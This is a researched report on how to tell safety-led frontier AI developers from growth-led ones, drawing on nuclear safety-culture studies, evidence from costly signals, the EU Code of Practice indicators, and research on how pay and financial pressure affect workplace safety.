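# Safety culture and incentives at frontier AI developers compared with commercial firms

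## Safety culture, commercial culture and the companies compared

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability currently available. Several of these companies present safety as their guiding principle. They also raise capital, compete for customers, pay staff in shares and ship products, much as other fast-growing technology firms do. Safety and commercial goals are compatible most of the time, but they can conflict. For example, a team testing a new model for dangerous capabilities may find behaviour it cannot explain and want three more weeks, when the launch is due on Tuesday and a large block of revenue depends on that date.

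A single delayed launch is weak evidence of a company's culture, because a company can delay for more than one reason. A safety-led company gives up revenue, speed or market position for safety when no law or customer forces it to, while a growth-led company invests in safety only as far as this serves growth, reputation or legal compliance. A growth-led company may still employ many safety researchers, and may well delay a launch if a faulty model would embarrass it.

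The developers differ in who owns them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Its investors and staff hold its shares. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is also a public benefit corporation, and a non-profit foundation controls it. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company. Meta is also listed, though its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes. xAI, which makes Grok, is part of the group of companies Elon Musk controls. Of the Chinese developers, Alibaba is listed, Moonshot AI is a venture-funded start-up, and DeepSeek is an offshoot of a hedge fund.

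### What safety culture means

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in 1986, in a report on the Chernobyl accident, but left its meaning open. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the same group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of an organisation and its staff that give plant safety overriding priority, so that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The group added that good procedures are not enough if staff follow them mechanically. It expected a plant's safety policy to override production and project schedules where necessary, and managers not to tie rewards to output alone.

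The group also foresaw that everyone in the industry would reply, "But this is what we do already", so it attached a long list of questions for organisations to ask themselves. Many call for specific examples, which are harder to give than assurances. One question, which closely resembles the launch case, is whether managers use a safety delay in starting up a plant to show that safety comes first. Another is whether anyone can name a promotion that depended on the candidate's attitude to safety. For research organisations, the questions include whether researchers state the limits of their results and where they can appeal if a first warning has no effect.

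Safety culture is the shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other aims. The emphasis on assumptions comes from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, whose *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010) divides culture into three levels. Artefacts are what a visitor can see or hear, such as the office layout, the organisation chart and the published list of values. Stated values are what members say they ought to do. Underlying assumptions are the deepest level, and members hold them so firmly that they cannot conceive of acting any other way.

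Artefacts are easy to observe but hard to interpret. Schein gives the example of pyramids, which the Egyptians built as tombs and the Maya built as both tombs and temples. A developer's safety framework is also an artefact. It is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them, and two companies could publish almost the same text and use it quite differently. Stated values can mislead too. Hewlett-Packard promoted consensus and teamwork under the name "The HP Way", but engineers in its computer division learned that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

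Schein also explained how the deepest level of culture forms. A leader proposes something, it works repeatedly, and people eventually forget that it was ever a proposal. If that is right, a company that has released early several times without visible harm will come to treat early release as safe, even if nobody has ever argued that it is. Schein gives two examples of such assumptions. Engineers find it inconceivable to design something unsafe on purpose, and people in a capitalist country find it inconceivable to design a business to run at a constant loss. Both assumptions presumably hold inside an AI company, but the theory doesn't predict which gives way when they conflict over a launch. In a passage that nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* reproduces, Schein advises looking for places where behaviour conflicts with stated values and then asking what drives the behaviour.

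### Climate, policy and incentives

Safety climate is narrower than safety culture and refers to what staff say in surveys about how their employer treats safety. Bergman and Payne (2018), in *Interdisciplinary collaborations facilitate safety climate research*, describe climate as employees' perceptions of what the organisation expects, and culture as shared motives, identities and values. Typical survey items cover whether a supervisor refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule, or whether senior managers consider safety when they set the pace of production. These items are good because they cover conflicts between safety and other aims, rather than safety in general.

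One company can have several safety climates. Zohar and Luria (2005) studied how supervisors handle competing demands such as safety and productivity, and found that work groups differed less where formal procedures limited supervisors' discretion. If a developer lets teams set their own release practices, its product and safety staff might therefore answer a safety survey quite differently, and a company-wide average would hide that difference.

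Schein (1999), in *Sense and Nonsense about Culture and Climate*, argued that such surveys measure climate rather than culture, because their designers must decide beforehand what to ask about. Even a score that correlates with performance may do so for an unwelcome reason, for instance because coercive managers get results whatever norms they enforce.

An organisation's incentives can conflict with its written policy. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on occupational health, describes organisations that name health and safety as key values in their policies but then build measures and rewards that promote the opposite. In the launch case, the policy might require the tests to finish first, and a survey might show that most staff expect managers to respect the policy. The product manager's bonus might still depend on launching on Tuesday. The assumption that the date is fixed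 might be visible only in the meeting, where everyone asks how to shorten the tests and nobody thinks to ask whether to move the date.

### Three kinds of company to compare with

When critics compare AI developers with commercial firms, they usually have fast-growth technology firms in mind. Venture investors buy stakes in many young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously and pay for the rest, so managers set steep targets for users or revenue. They release products early and fix them later. This is sensible for a photo-sharing app, because faults do little harm and an update can remove them. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations building AI have kept this habit, prizing speed and novelty for fear of falling behind competitors.

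Releasing a product and fixing its faults later works badly when a fault can cause irreversible harm. In 2018 an automated test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman with a bicycle after failing to recognise her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues point out that Uber had used a human as the backup to an automated system, which generally fails because people stop paying attention when they are not in active control.

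Meta offers a better inside view of growth-led behaviour. Its chief operating officer named a personal conference room "Only Good News", which Kroll and colleagues take as a sign of a culture that put revenue and growth above problems with products. Frances Haugen, a former employee, testified in 2021 that the company's own researchers had found that Instagram's algorithms significantly affected the mental health of teenage girls, and that the company systematically ignored their findings. Zuckerberg denied this, arguing that a company intent on ignoring research would hardly have funded so much of it. The room's name is weak evidence, since it may have been a joke. Haugen's testimony is stronger, and Zuckerberg's reply does not fully answer it, because a company can fund research and still not act on it. By Haugen's account, Meta had capable people studying harm but lacked a way for their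 findings to influence product decisions.

A mature listed company answers to public shareholders, publishes audited accounts, keeps a compliance department and has a reputation to lose. It therefore tends to manage risks for which the law or the courts already impose a financial cost. It is less reliable at acting on warnings that threaten a profitable line of business. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank found in an internal stress test that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in a run by depositors.

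High-hazard operators, such as nuclear plants and airlines, are organisations whose failures can kill many people and whose safety culture outsiders formally assess. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses nuclear plants in the United States. Its *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors* dates the agency's work on safety culture to 1989, when it issued the first of two policy statements. Together, the statements covered conduct in control rooms and workers' freedom to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The discovery in 2002 of serious degradation in the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant led the NRC to look for weaknesses in safety culture during its inspections.

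This third group has had its own failures of safety culture. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) named the lack of a strong nuclear safety culture as an important contributing factor in that disaster. In the United States, *NRC and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2014), a commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists, complained that the NRC had declared a positive safety culture important without requiring plant owners to have one. An operator may also be careful because an inspector can shut its reactor, so high-hazard operators are examples of careful practice but are not necessarily safety-led.

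### Whether culture predicts accidents

Judging a company by its safety culture assumes that the culture is related to accidents. Researchers have mostly tested this with safety climate surveys, because these produce a numerical score. They calculate the correlation, from −1 to +1, between workforces' scores and their injuries. A negative correlation means that better scores go with fewer injuries, and its square is the share of variation that the two have in common.

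The usual starting point is three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies: one by Sharon Clarke (2006), *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) and *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010). The figures below come from *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014), which collected them from these meta-analyses.

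| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Studies pooled | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Climate and earlier accidents | 25 | −0.22 |
| Clarke | Climate and later accidents | 6 | −0.35 |
| Christian and colleagues | Organisational climate and safety outcomes | 6 | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Organisational climate and injury rates | 11 | −0.24 |

Safety climate shares between 5% and 15% of its variation with accidents and injuries, which is a modest connection. It correlates more strongly with safe behaviour, at 0.43 to 0.61, but workers reported that behaviour themselves, and people who rate their employer's safety highly may also rate their own conduct highly.

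The direction of cause is harder to establish. Many studies surveyed staff after the injuries had happened, and a worker who has just seen a colleague fall from a ladder will naturally think less of the employer's attention to safety. Beus and colleagues separated the two directions and found that injuries predicted organisational climate better than climate predicted injuries. Clarke had found the reverse, though in an analysis that mixed individual and group perceptions. Both effects probably exist. Beus and colleagues also found that the link between climate and injuries weakened when researchers counted injuries over longer periods, and that management's perceived commitment to safety predicted injuries more reliably than any other dimension of climate.

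Morrow and colleagues studied the same question in nuclear power, where an earlier review for the NRC had found less evidence than in the chemical industry. In the summer of 2010 they invited 6,333 randomly chosen staff and long-term contractors to complete an online survey. They received 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, or 97% of the operating plants in the country. The final questionnaire had 60 items. The researchers averaged the answers for each site and compared them with eleven measures of performance from the same year and the year after.

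The overall culture score correlated significantly with six of the eleven measures in 2010 and seven in 2011, with coefficients from about −0.26 to −0.45. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 22 comparisons, so thirteen is far more than chance would explain, even if several of the measures overlap. Plants with better scores had fewer unplanned scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns), with correlations of −0.37 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011. However, only three measures correlated significantly with the score in both years, and Morrow and colleagues judged the links generally weaker after a year. The overall score had no significant correlation with the rate of ordinary industrial accidents in either year.

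Staff agreed almost unanimously that raising safety concerns was their own responsibility, but their answers on this predicted almost nothing about performance. Their agreement that safety took priority over production predicted only slightly more. The parts of the survey that tracked performance most often were the quality of decision-making and a questioning attitude, meaning that people promptly identify and report conditions that could affect safety. Sincere declarations about safety from the staff of any company should therefore carry less weight.

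Morrow and colleagues cautioned that one survey at one time cannot establish that culture causes performance, and that no accepted score separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one. They worked for the regulator and for the industry's own oversight institute, which owned the survey data. It is reasonable to conclude that safety culture surveys give some indication of how a plant will run, but that a good score guarantees very little.

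### Why AI companies are harder to judge

Repeating the nuclear study on AI developers would be nearly impossible. Morrow and colleagues had 63 sites doing the same job under one regulator, while there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers. They mention a study of thirteen offshore oil and gas installations in which the correlations were in the expected direction but none reached significance. Nuclear researchers also get round the rarity of accidents by counting lesser events such as scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns), which mean the same thing at every plant. AI developers have no equally well-established type of event to count.

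*Building a Culture of Safety for AI* points out that people pay attention to a risk when they meet it constantly or could suffer from it themselves, whereas most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on others. Established safety cultures rely on checklists and drills for present dangers, which do not transfer easily to a harm that has not yet happened. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a developer that halved its testing might look no different for years. The essay also asserts that airlines and nuclear operators put safety before profit and that AI companies do not. The claim about AI companies needs evidence, and Fukushima counts against the claim about nuclear operators.

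Specialists also disagree about what safe operation would be. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, calls the criteria for identifying safety risks in complex social settings unclear and contested, and adds the old engineering lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, software that predicts crime can pass every test of fairness and still do harm when used by a police force that already patrols some neighbourhoods too heavily. Specialists disagree about which dangers count, too. Developers' safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophic capabilities, such as help with making weapons, while Kroll and colleagues reject the debate about existential risk from future AI as a distraction from harms in real systems. An assessor who shares their view and one who worries mainly about catastrophe could agree on every fact about a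 company and still grade it differently.

Kroll and colleagues warn companies against adopting the visible practices of an airline and calling the result a safety culture. Drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, they argue that engineers tend to treat culture as something to install, like an operating system, when it grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power. They give the example of an appointed devil's advocate, which experiments have found to have limited effects when the dissent is not authentic or when colleagues see it as a procedural exercise. A culture can make it legitimate for a junior pilot to override a senior one, but Kroll and colleagues argue that whether the override holds depends on the organisation having decided beforehand to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger disaster. For a model with a scheduled release, that means deciding before anyone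 knows what the tests will find or how much revenue will depend on the date.

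## Choosing evidence that separates a safety-led company from a growth-led one

Much of what an outsider can learn about an AI developer fits a safety-led company and a growth-led one equally well. An observation helps to classify the company only if it is more likely for one kind than for the other. Intelligence analysts use the same rule, which Richards Heuer set out in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 handbook for them. Heuer gives the example of a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause one.

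Heuer gives an example, with invented evidence, of judging whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement does not help answer this, since he might promise restraint and then attack, or threaten an attack and do nothing. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents do help, because Iraq would be more likely to make them if it were planning to retaliate. Heuer says analysts go wrong when they choose a favourite explanation, find plenty of evidence that fits it, and overlook that most of this evidence fits the alternatives too. A developer's admirers can make this mistake when citing its safety publications, as can its critics when citing its fundraising.

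### What both kinds of company do

Mission statements have almost no value as evidence. *The Value of Corporate Values* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2011) found that 85% of a sample of large American companies posted values on their websites, most often innovation and integrity. The posted values did not correlate with the values that employees, or even managers, held. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Sapienza, Guiso and Zingales, 2015) found that proclaimed values appeared irrelevant to company performance, but that companies did better if their employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical. The employees' views came from surveys at more than 1,000 firms, according to Chicago Booth Review (2014). Neither study was about safety, but they give little reason to expect better evidence from an AI company's website.

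Frontier developers' declarations are also much alike, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out. In September 2026 executives from Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House pledge to keep their AI in check. The pledge had no legal force, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). A growth-led company would have no reason to refuse such a pledge, so signing it doesn't distinguish a company as safety-led.

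Published policies are only slightly better evidence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight had conditions for halting its development. Meta's framework had both, although according to Frances Haugen the company had ignored its own research on harm to teenagers.

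Fast growth is equally poor evidence that a company isn't safety-led. A safety-led developer needs revenue to train frontier models, and may believe that it can influence the technology only if it is a leading developer. It competes with other developers for the same researchers, so it will probably pay them in shares. Secrecy is ambiguous too. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that publishing safety research might help people defeat the safeguards, which would worry a safety-led company, or help competitors, which would worry a growth-led one.

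### Observations that separate them

Better evidence comes from conduct in which a company gives something up. For example, it might delay a model it could have sold, even though no law, customer or embarrassing fault required it to wait. It might also reserve enough money to keep paying its staff while it pauses training or sales. Another sign is that people who oppose a launch keep their jobs and their prospects. Disclosing bad news is also evidence, and is most informative when the company does it before a journalist or regulator finds out.

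| Observation | Prediction if safety-led | Prediction if growth-led |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement about safety | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| Published safety framework | Almost certain | Likely, since peers have one |
| Fast growth | Likely, to pay for research | Likely, as the main aim |
| Share-based pay | Likely, to recruit | Likely, to recruit |
| Secrecy about methods | Common, to prevent misuse | Common, to protect an advantage |
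| Unforced delay of a major model | Occasional | Rare |
| Money reserved for a pause | Plausible | Unlikely, as growth has first call on it |
| Protected dissent | Likely, even when it costs a launch | Likely only while it costs little |
| Prompt disclosure of bad news | Likely | Unlikely unless a leak is coming |

Heuer advises analysts to try to disprove each hypothesis, because one clearly inconsistent fact can outweigh a long list of consistent ones. This is hard to do with companies, since a safety-led company can employ one vindictive manager and a growth-led company can have one cautious quarter. In such cases, estimating how likely each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, a refinement Heuer recommends, works better than rejecting a hypothesis outright.

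### The arithmetic for one observation

The likelihood ratio measures how well an observation separates the two descriptions. It is the probability of the observation if the company is safety-led, divided by its probability if the company is growth-led. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. For someone who starts at even odds, the calculation reduces to

estimate that the company is safety-led = *s* / (*s* + *g*),

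where *s* and *g* are those two probabilities. An unforced delay, for example, gives 30 / (30 + 5), or 86%. The probabilities below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Observation | If safety-led | If growth-led | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| No published framework | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
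| Unforced quarter's delay of a flagship model | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |
| No such delay | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 42% |

Publishing a safety framework barely raises the estimated probability that a company is safety-led, but not publishing one lowers it a lot, because nearly every safety-led company would publish one. The 95% figure assumes that a company's peers and regulators expect such a document. In China they may not, so it would be rash to put DeepSeek at 20% because METR's list contained no Chinese developer.

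The reverse is true of delays. A safety-led company may go years without finding a reason to delay, so the absence of a delay is unsurprising under either description, though it is still some evidence that the company is growth-led. On these numbers, an assessor has a 17.5% chance of seeing a delay and an 82.5% chance of not seeing one, and the two resulting estimates, weighted by those chances, average exactly 50%, which is the starting estimate. An assessor who treats a delay as strong evidence of safety therefore can't consistently ignore its absence.

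The result is very sensitive to how often growth-led companies appear to make unforced delays. If they appeared to do so 15% of the time, perhaps because they presented a shortage of chips as caution, the estimate would rise only to 67%. The starting estimate matters too. A sceptic who began at 20% would reach 60% after seeing a delay with a likelihood ratio of 6.

The calculation also assumes that every company is either safety-led or growth-led. Heuer tells analysts to lay out the evidence, then reconsider their hypotheses and ask whether any are missing. One obvious missing hypothesis is that a company is safety-led about biological weapons but growth-led about its chatbot's effects on lonely teenagers.

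### Costly signals

An unforced delay has a high ratio because a company without the claimed priorities would find it too expensive to imitate. Economists call such an action a costly signal. Michael Spence developed the theory for markets in which one side knows more than the other. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the better-informed side can make its private information credible by taking observable and costly actions. Stanford News' *Stanford's Spence wins Nobel for economics* gives the example of a car dealer who offers a warranty. The warranty costs the dealer little if the car is good, but means paying for repairs if it is bad.

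An action helps distinguish a safety-led company from a growth-led one when it is a smaller sacrifice for the safety-led company. An expensive safety conference costs both the same, so holding one is weak evidence. Delaying a release by three months is stronger evidence, because a safety-led company places more value on the extra testing time.

CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds of costly signal by when the sender bears the cost and whether it can recover it. A company ties its hands by making a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models, and bears a cost only if it breaks the promise. It incurs sunk costs at the outset, for instance by building testing facilities, and instalment costs over time, for instance by submitting to continuing verification. It also incurs reducible costs at the outset but can recover them later,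 as it might after investing in models whose workings people can interpret.

For judging AI developers, two of these have obvious weaknesses. A public commitment is credible only to the extent that someone would punish a breach, so it is weak evidence if customers are indifferent and no court will enforce it. Reducible costs are weak evidence because a growth-led company will also pay a cost that it expects to recover.

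*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is about signals between states, but two of the problems it describes also apply to companies. First, an aggressive state may feign restraint and wait if the eventual gain is large enough, and a developer that expects AI to become the largest market in history might consider a quarter's lost revenue a small price for appearing cautious. Second, intentions can change when new leaders take over or existing ones change their minds, so a sacrifice made under earlier leaders is weaker evidence about the company today. Patell and Guest see more promise in sacrifices that change an actor's incentives than in those that only convey information. For a company, that might mean giving outsiders the power to stop a release.

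### Safety that customers pay for

The main confound is that safety work is often profitable. A bank that buys an AI model wants it to keep account details private and be polite to customers, so a growth-led developer will work hard on both. Safety work of this sort therefore doesn't help distinguish a safety-led company from a growth-led one.

Delaney and colleagues list three commercial incentives for safety research. A good reputation attracts staff and customers, regulation may require the work, and the results may make the product more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training, began as a safety technique and turned out to make models more helpful. Delaney and colleagues concede that no clear boundary separates safety research from capabilities research.

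*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback. Three approaches had few or no papers and little prospect of stronger commercial incentives: building small demonstrations of deceptive or otherwise worrying AI behaviour to test remedies on them (one paper), studying risks from interactions between AI systems (none), and designing intrinsically safe systems (two).

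Those three papers don't reliably measure how little safety research companies do without a commercial reason. The three approaches were chosen partly because there was little research on them, the count omits unpublished work, and researchers may avoid an approach because they think it won't succeed. The data are also more than two years old. Still, research that neither customers nor regulators reward is better evidence of a company's priorities than its total spending on safety.

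Even a restricted release can have a commercial side. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 but gave selected technology partners access. A safety-led company might release a model this way to give defenders a head start against hackers, but a growth-led company might do the same to please important customers.

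### How an indicator loses its value

Once companies know that outsiders judge them by an indicator, growth-led companies adopt it too, and its likelihood ratio falls towards 1. Finding a published safety framework would raise a 50% estimate that a company is safety-led to 83% if only 20% of growth-led companies published one, but to 54% if 80% did.

METR dates the first safety framework to September 2023. In May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so for those companies the document is evidence of obeying the law. Restricted release may also be becoming standard practice. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) summarises a TIME article reporting that, by April 2026, leading companies were increasingly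 limiting access to their most capable models.

Staff may come to carry out risk management for its own sake, whether or not it still reduces risk. Kroll and colleagues list this among the hazards that incentives create, and describe how Boeing, under business pressure, suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8. The subsystem had performed well in a military tanker, and Boeing argued to regulators that this was enough evidence. But the airliner differed from the tanker in important ways that nobody communicated to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

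Heuer suggests scoring each item of evidence for how easily someone could conceal, manipulate or fake it. An email written during a launch dispute and disclosed years later in a lawsuit would score far better than a blog post about the company's culture. A voluntary launch delay also scores fairly well, because a company that delays only to look safe still loses the quarter's revenue.

### The European Union's indicators

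The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, has a safety and security chapter for providers of the most advanced models. Measure 8.3 of that chapter, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to promoting "a healthy risk culture" and lists seven example indicators. The list joins them with "and/or", so a company need not satisfy them all.

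Signing the Code does little to distinguish a safety-led company from a growth-led one. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list. Signatories get streamlined compliance and more predictable enforcement, since the Commission has said it will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. A growth-led company would want those benefits too. Not signing is slightly more informative, but a company might decline because it objects to the Code's legal terms or its copyright chapter.

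A developer's conduct before August 2026 is better evidence of its priorities than its conduct since then. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies now face fines of up to 3% of global turnover, so even a growth-led company has enough reason to comply.

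Two of the seven indicators take almost no effort to meet. One is "setting the tone for a healthy systemic risk culture from the top", for example by having leaders explain the company's framework to staff. The other is informing workers every year of the whistleblower protection policy. A growth-led company could quickly do both, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An outline framework that METR (2025) based on the Code already has a numbered section for promoting a healthy risk culture, which any company could fill in.

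The indicator on open challenge, "allowing clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk", is not much better at separating the two kinds of company, because many growth-led companies let staff object and then launch anyway. A specific decision that changed because somebody objected would be much stronger evidence.

The indicator on incentives is probably the best of the seven. It covers the pay and independence of the staff who assess systemic risk, and is meant to discourage excessive risk-taking and biased assessments. A growth-led company would find this hard to accept if it meant that safety staff earned nothing extra when a launch went ahead, or that the head of product had no say over their careers. But the Code specifies only "sufficient" independence, so an assessor would have to see contracts and reporting lines. Measure 8.2, on resources, is not on the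 list of indicators but may be just as useful. It includes computing power, and giving more of that to safety teams often leaves less for product teams.

The survey indicator measures whether staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for raising them and understand the framework. Any company can teach staff the channels and the framework, so comfort is better evidence, provided the company publishes the results whatever they are. The American nuclear survey is a reason for caution, because staff's answers about raising concerns barely predicted performance there.

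One criterion for reporting channels is that they "are actively used and reports are acted upon appropriately". The number of reports is hard to interpret, because a low number can mean that there are few problems or that staff are afraid to report them. Managers' responses to reports better distinguish a safety-led company from a growth-led one, especially where acting on a report cost money.

The Code rules out retaliation through dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and hostile work environments. A proven case of retaliation would count heavily against a company's claim to be safety-led, but a clean record is consistent with either kind of company, since one whose staff are too afraid to speak has nobody to punish. EU whistleblower law also applies independently of the Code, so some of this restraint is compulsory. The indicator centres on information that people give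 to the authorities, so a company might satisfy it and still dismiss someone for talking to a journalist.

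## Tracing how investors and pay affect safety decisions

The Code's indicator on pay addresses a problem that economists have studied in detail. Most jobs contain several tasks, and employers can measure some much better than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) pointed out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that a bonus in such a job makes people work harder and also steers them towards the tasks that earn it. Their first example is teachers. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' scores in basic skills tests argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989, one teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her pupils the test answers.

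### How rewards move effort

Suppose an AI researcher works 40 hours a week. Her employer pays $100 for each hour spent making a model more capable, because the results soon appear in benchmark scores and sales, and $60 for each hour of safety work. Each hour she moves to safety costs her $40, so she earns most by spending all 40 hours on capability, even if her employer sincerely wants her to spend 15 on safety and has told her so.

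| Pay scheme | All 40 hours on capability | 25 on capability, 15 on safety | All 40 hours on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for capability, $60 for safety | $4,000 | $3,400 | $2,400 |
| $100 for capability, $110 for safety | $4,000 | $4,150 | $4,400 |
| $80 for either | $3,200 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Flat salary | $3,200 | $3,200 | $3,200 |

Raising the safety rate to $110 doesn't produce the mix the employer wants, because the employee then puts all 40 hours into safety. Under equal rates or a flat salary, she loses nothing by working the 15 hours, so she has no financial reason to refuse. A flat salary also requires no measurement, while equal rates work only if the employer can tell an hour of good safety work from an hour of looking busy.

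Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for a contractor who renovates a house. The contractor divides attention between *t*₁, care and courtesy, which nobody can measure, and *t*₂, finishing on time, which the customer can measure roughly as *x*. The contractor's pay is

*S* = *αx* + *β*,

where *β* is a fixed fee and *α* is the strength of the bonus. The job is worth *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) to the customer, and *B*(0, *t*₂) = 0, meaning that a careless job is worthless however punctual it is. The model assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it. If *α* is zero, the contractor therefore splits the time as the customer asks. If *α* is above zero, all the attention goes to punctuality and the customer gets nothing of value. The best bonus is zero, even for a contractor who is indifferent to financial risk.

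The proof assumes that the employer suffers when employees neglect the unmeasured task. This is true of a developer whose product would be ruined by careless safety work, but much less so of one whose failures would mostly harm strangers, which might profit from offering the capability bonus. Flat salaries are therefore only modest evidence that a company is safety-led, since a growth-led company also has reason to pay them whenever poor safety work would drive away customers.

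People also work for reasons other than pay. A researcher who would give up $50 an hour to do safety work values a safety job paying $60 an hour as if it paid $110. She chooses it over capability work at $100, but switches if the capability rate rises to $120. Hiring people who care about safety can therefore offset a bad pay scheme, but only while the pay gap is smaller than the amount they would give up to do safety work.

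Measuring only part of the safety work can make matters worse, because a team judged by how often a model refuses a fixed list of harmful requests will concentrate on that list. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies. An employer can restrict the competing task, or divide the jobs so that one worker has the measurable tasks and a strong bonus while another has the unmeasurable tasks and weaker incentives. At an AI developer, dividing the jobs could mean bonuses for the product team and plain salaries for the safety team. Whoever decides between the two teams would then face the conflict, so an assessor should look first at how the company pays the person who approves launches.

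### Financial pressure in ordinary firms

The same reasoning applies to a whole company, because investors see its revenue every quarter but its safety work much less often. Researchers have tested this mainly by comparing workplace injuries with companies' finances.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, found that American companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts had an injury rate about 12% higher than other companies. At these companies, injuries were associated with cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight, and with higher output from workers, which suggests a faster pace or longer hours. Managers have good reason to strain to meet forecasts. eBay's shares fell 22% when its quarterly profit was one cent below the forecast.

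This correlation could have other causes, but it was weaker where injuries had worse consequences for managers: in heavily unionised industries, in states where compensation for injured workers is expensive, and in companies with many government contracts, since governments often restrict bids from firms with poor safety records. This pattern fits the explanation that managers under pressure neglect costs they can't easily see.

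A shortage of money appears to have a similar effect. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched government injury records for 2002 to 2009 with company accounts. A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's debt relative to its assets was followed the next year by a rise in injuries equal to 5.6% of the average rate. This link might exist only because heavy machinery is both dangerous and easy to borrow against. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore examined three events that changed some companies' cash flow but not others': a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the oil price. Together, these implied that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that safety spending is easy to cut because it pays off slowly and its benefits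 are hard to evaluate.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety worsened when lenders gained power over companies that had broken the terms of their loans.

Airlines are a closer comparison, since their accidents harm customers as well as staff. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American carriers between 1957 and 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record over time, which counts against the idea that good management explains both profits and safety. The effect seemed strongest among the smaller carriers, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents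 among the largest. One possible explanation she gives is that the regulator constrained the largest carriers more tightly. The wealthiest AI developers resemble those carriers in size, but no regulator inspects them the way aviation authorities inspect airlines.

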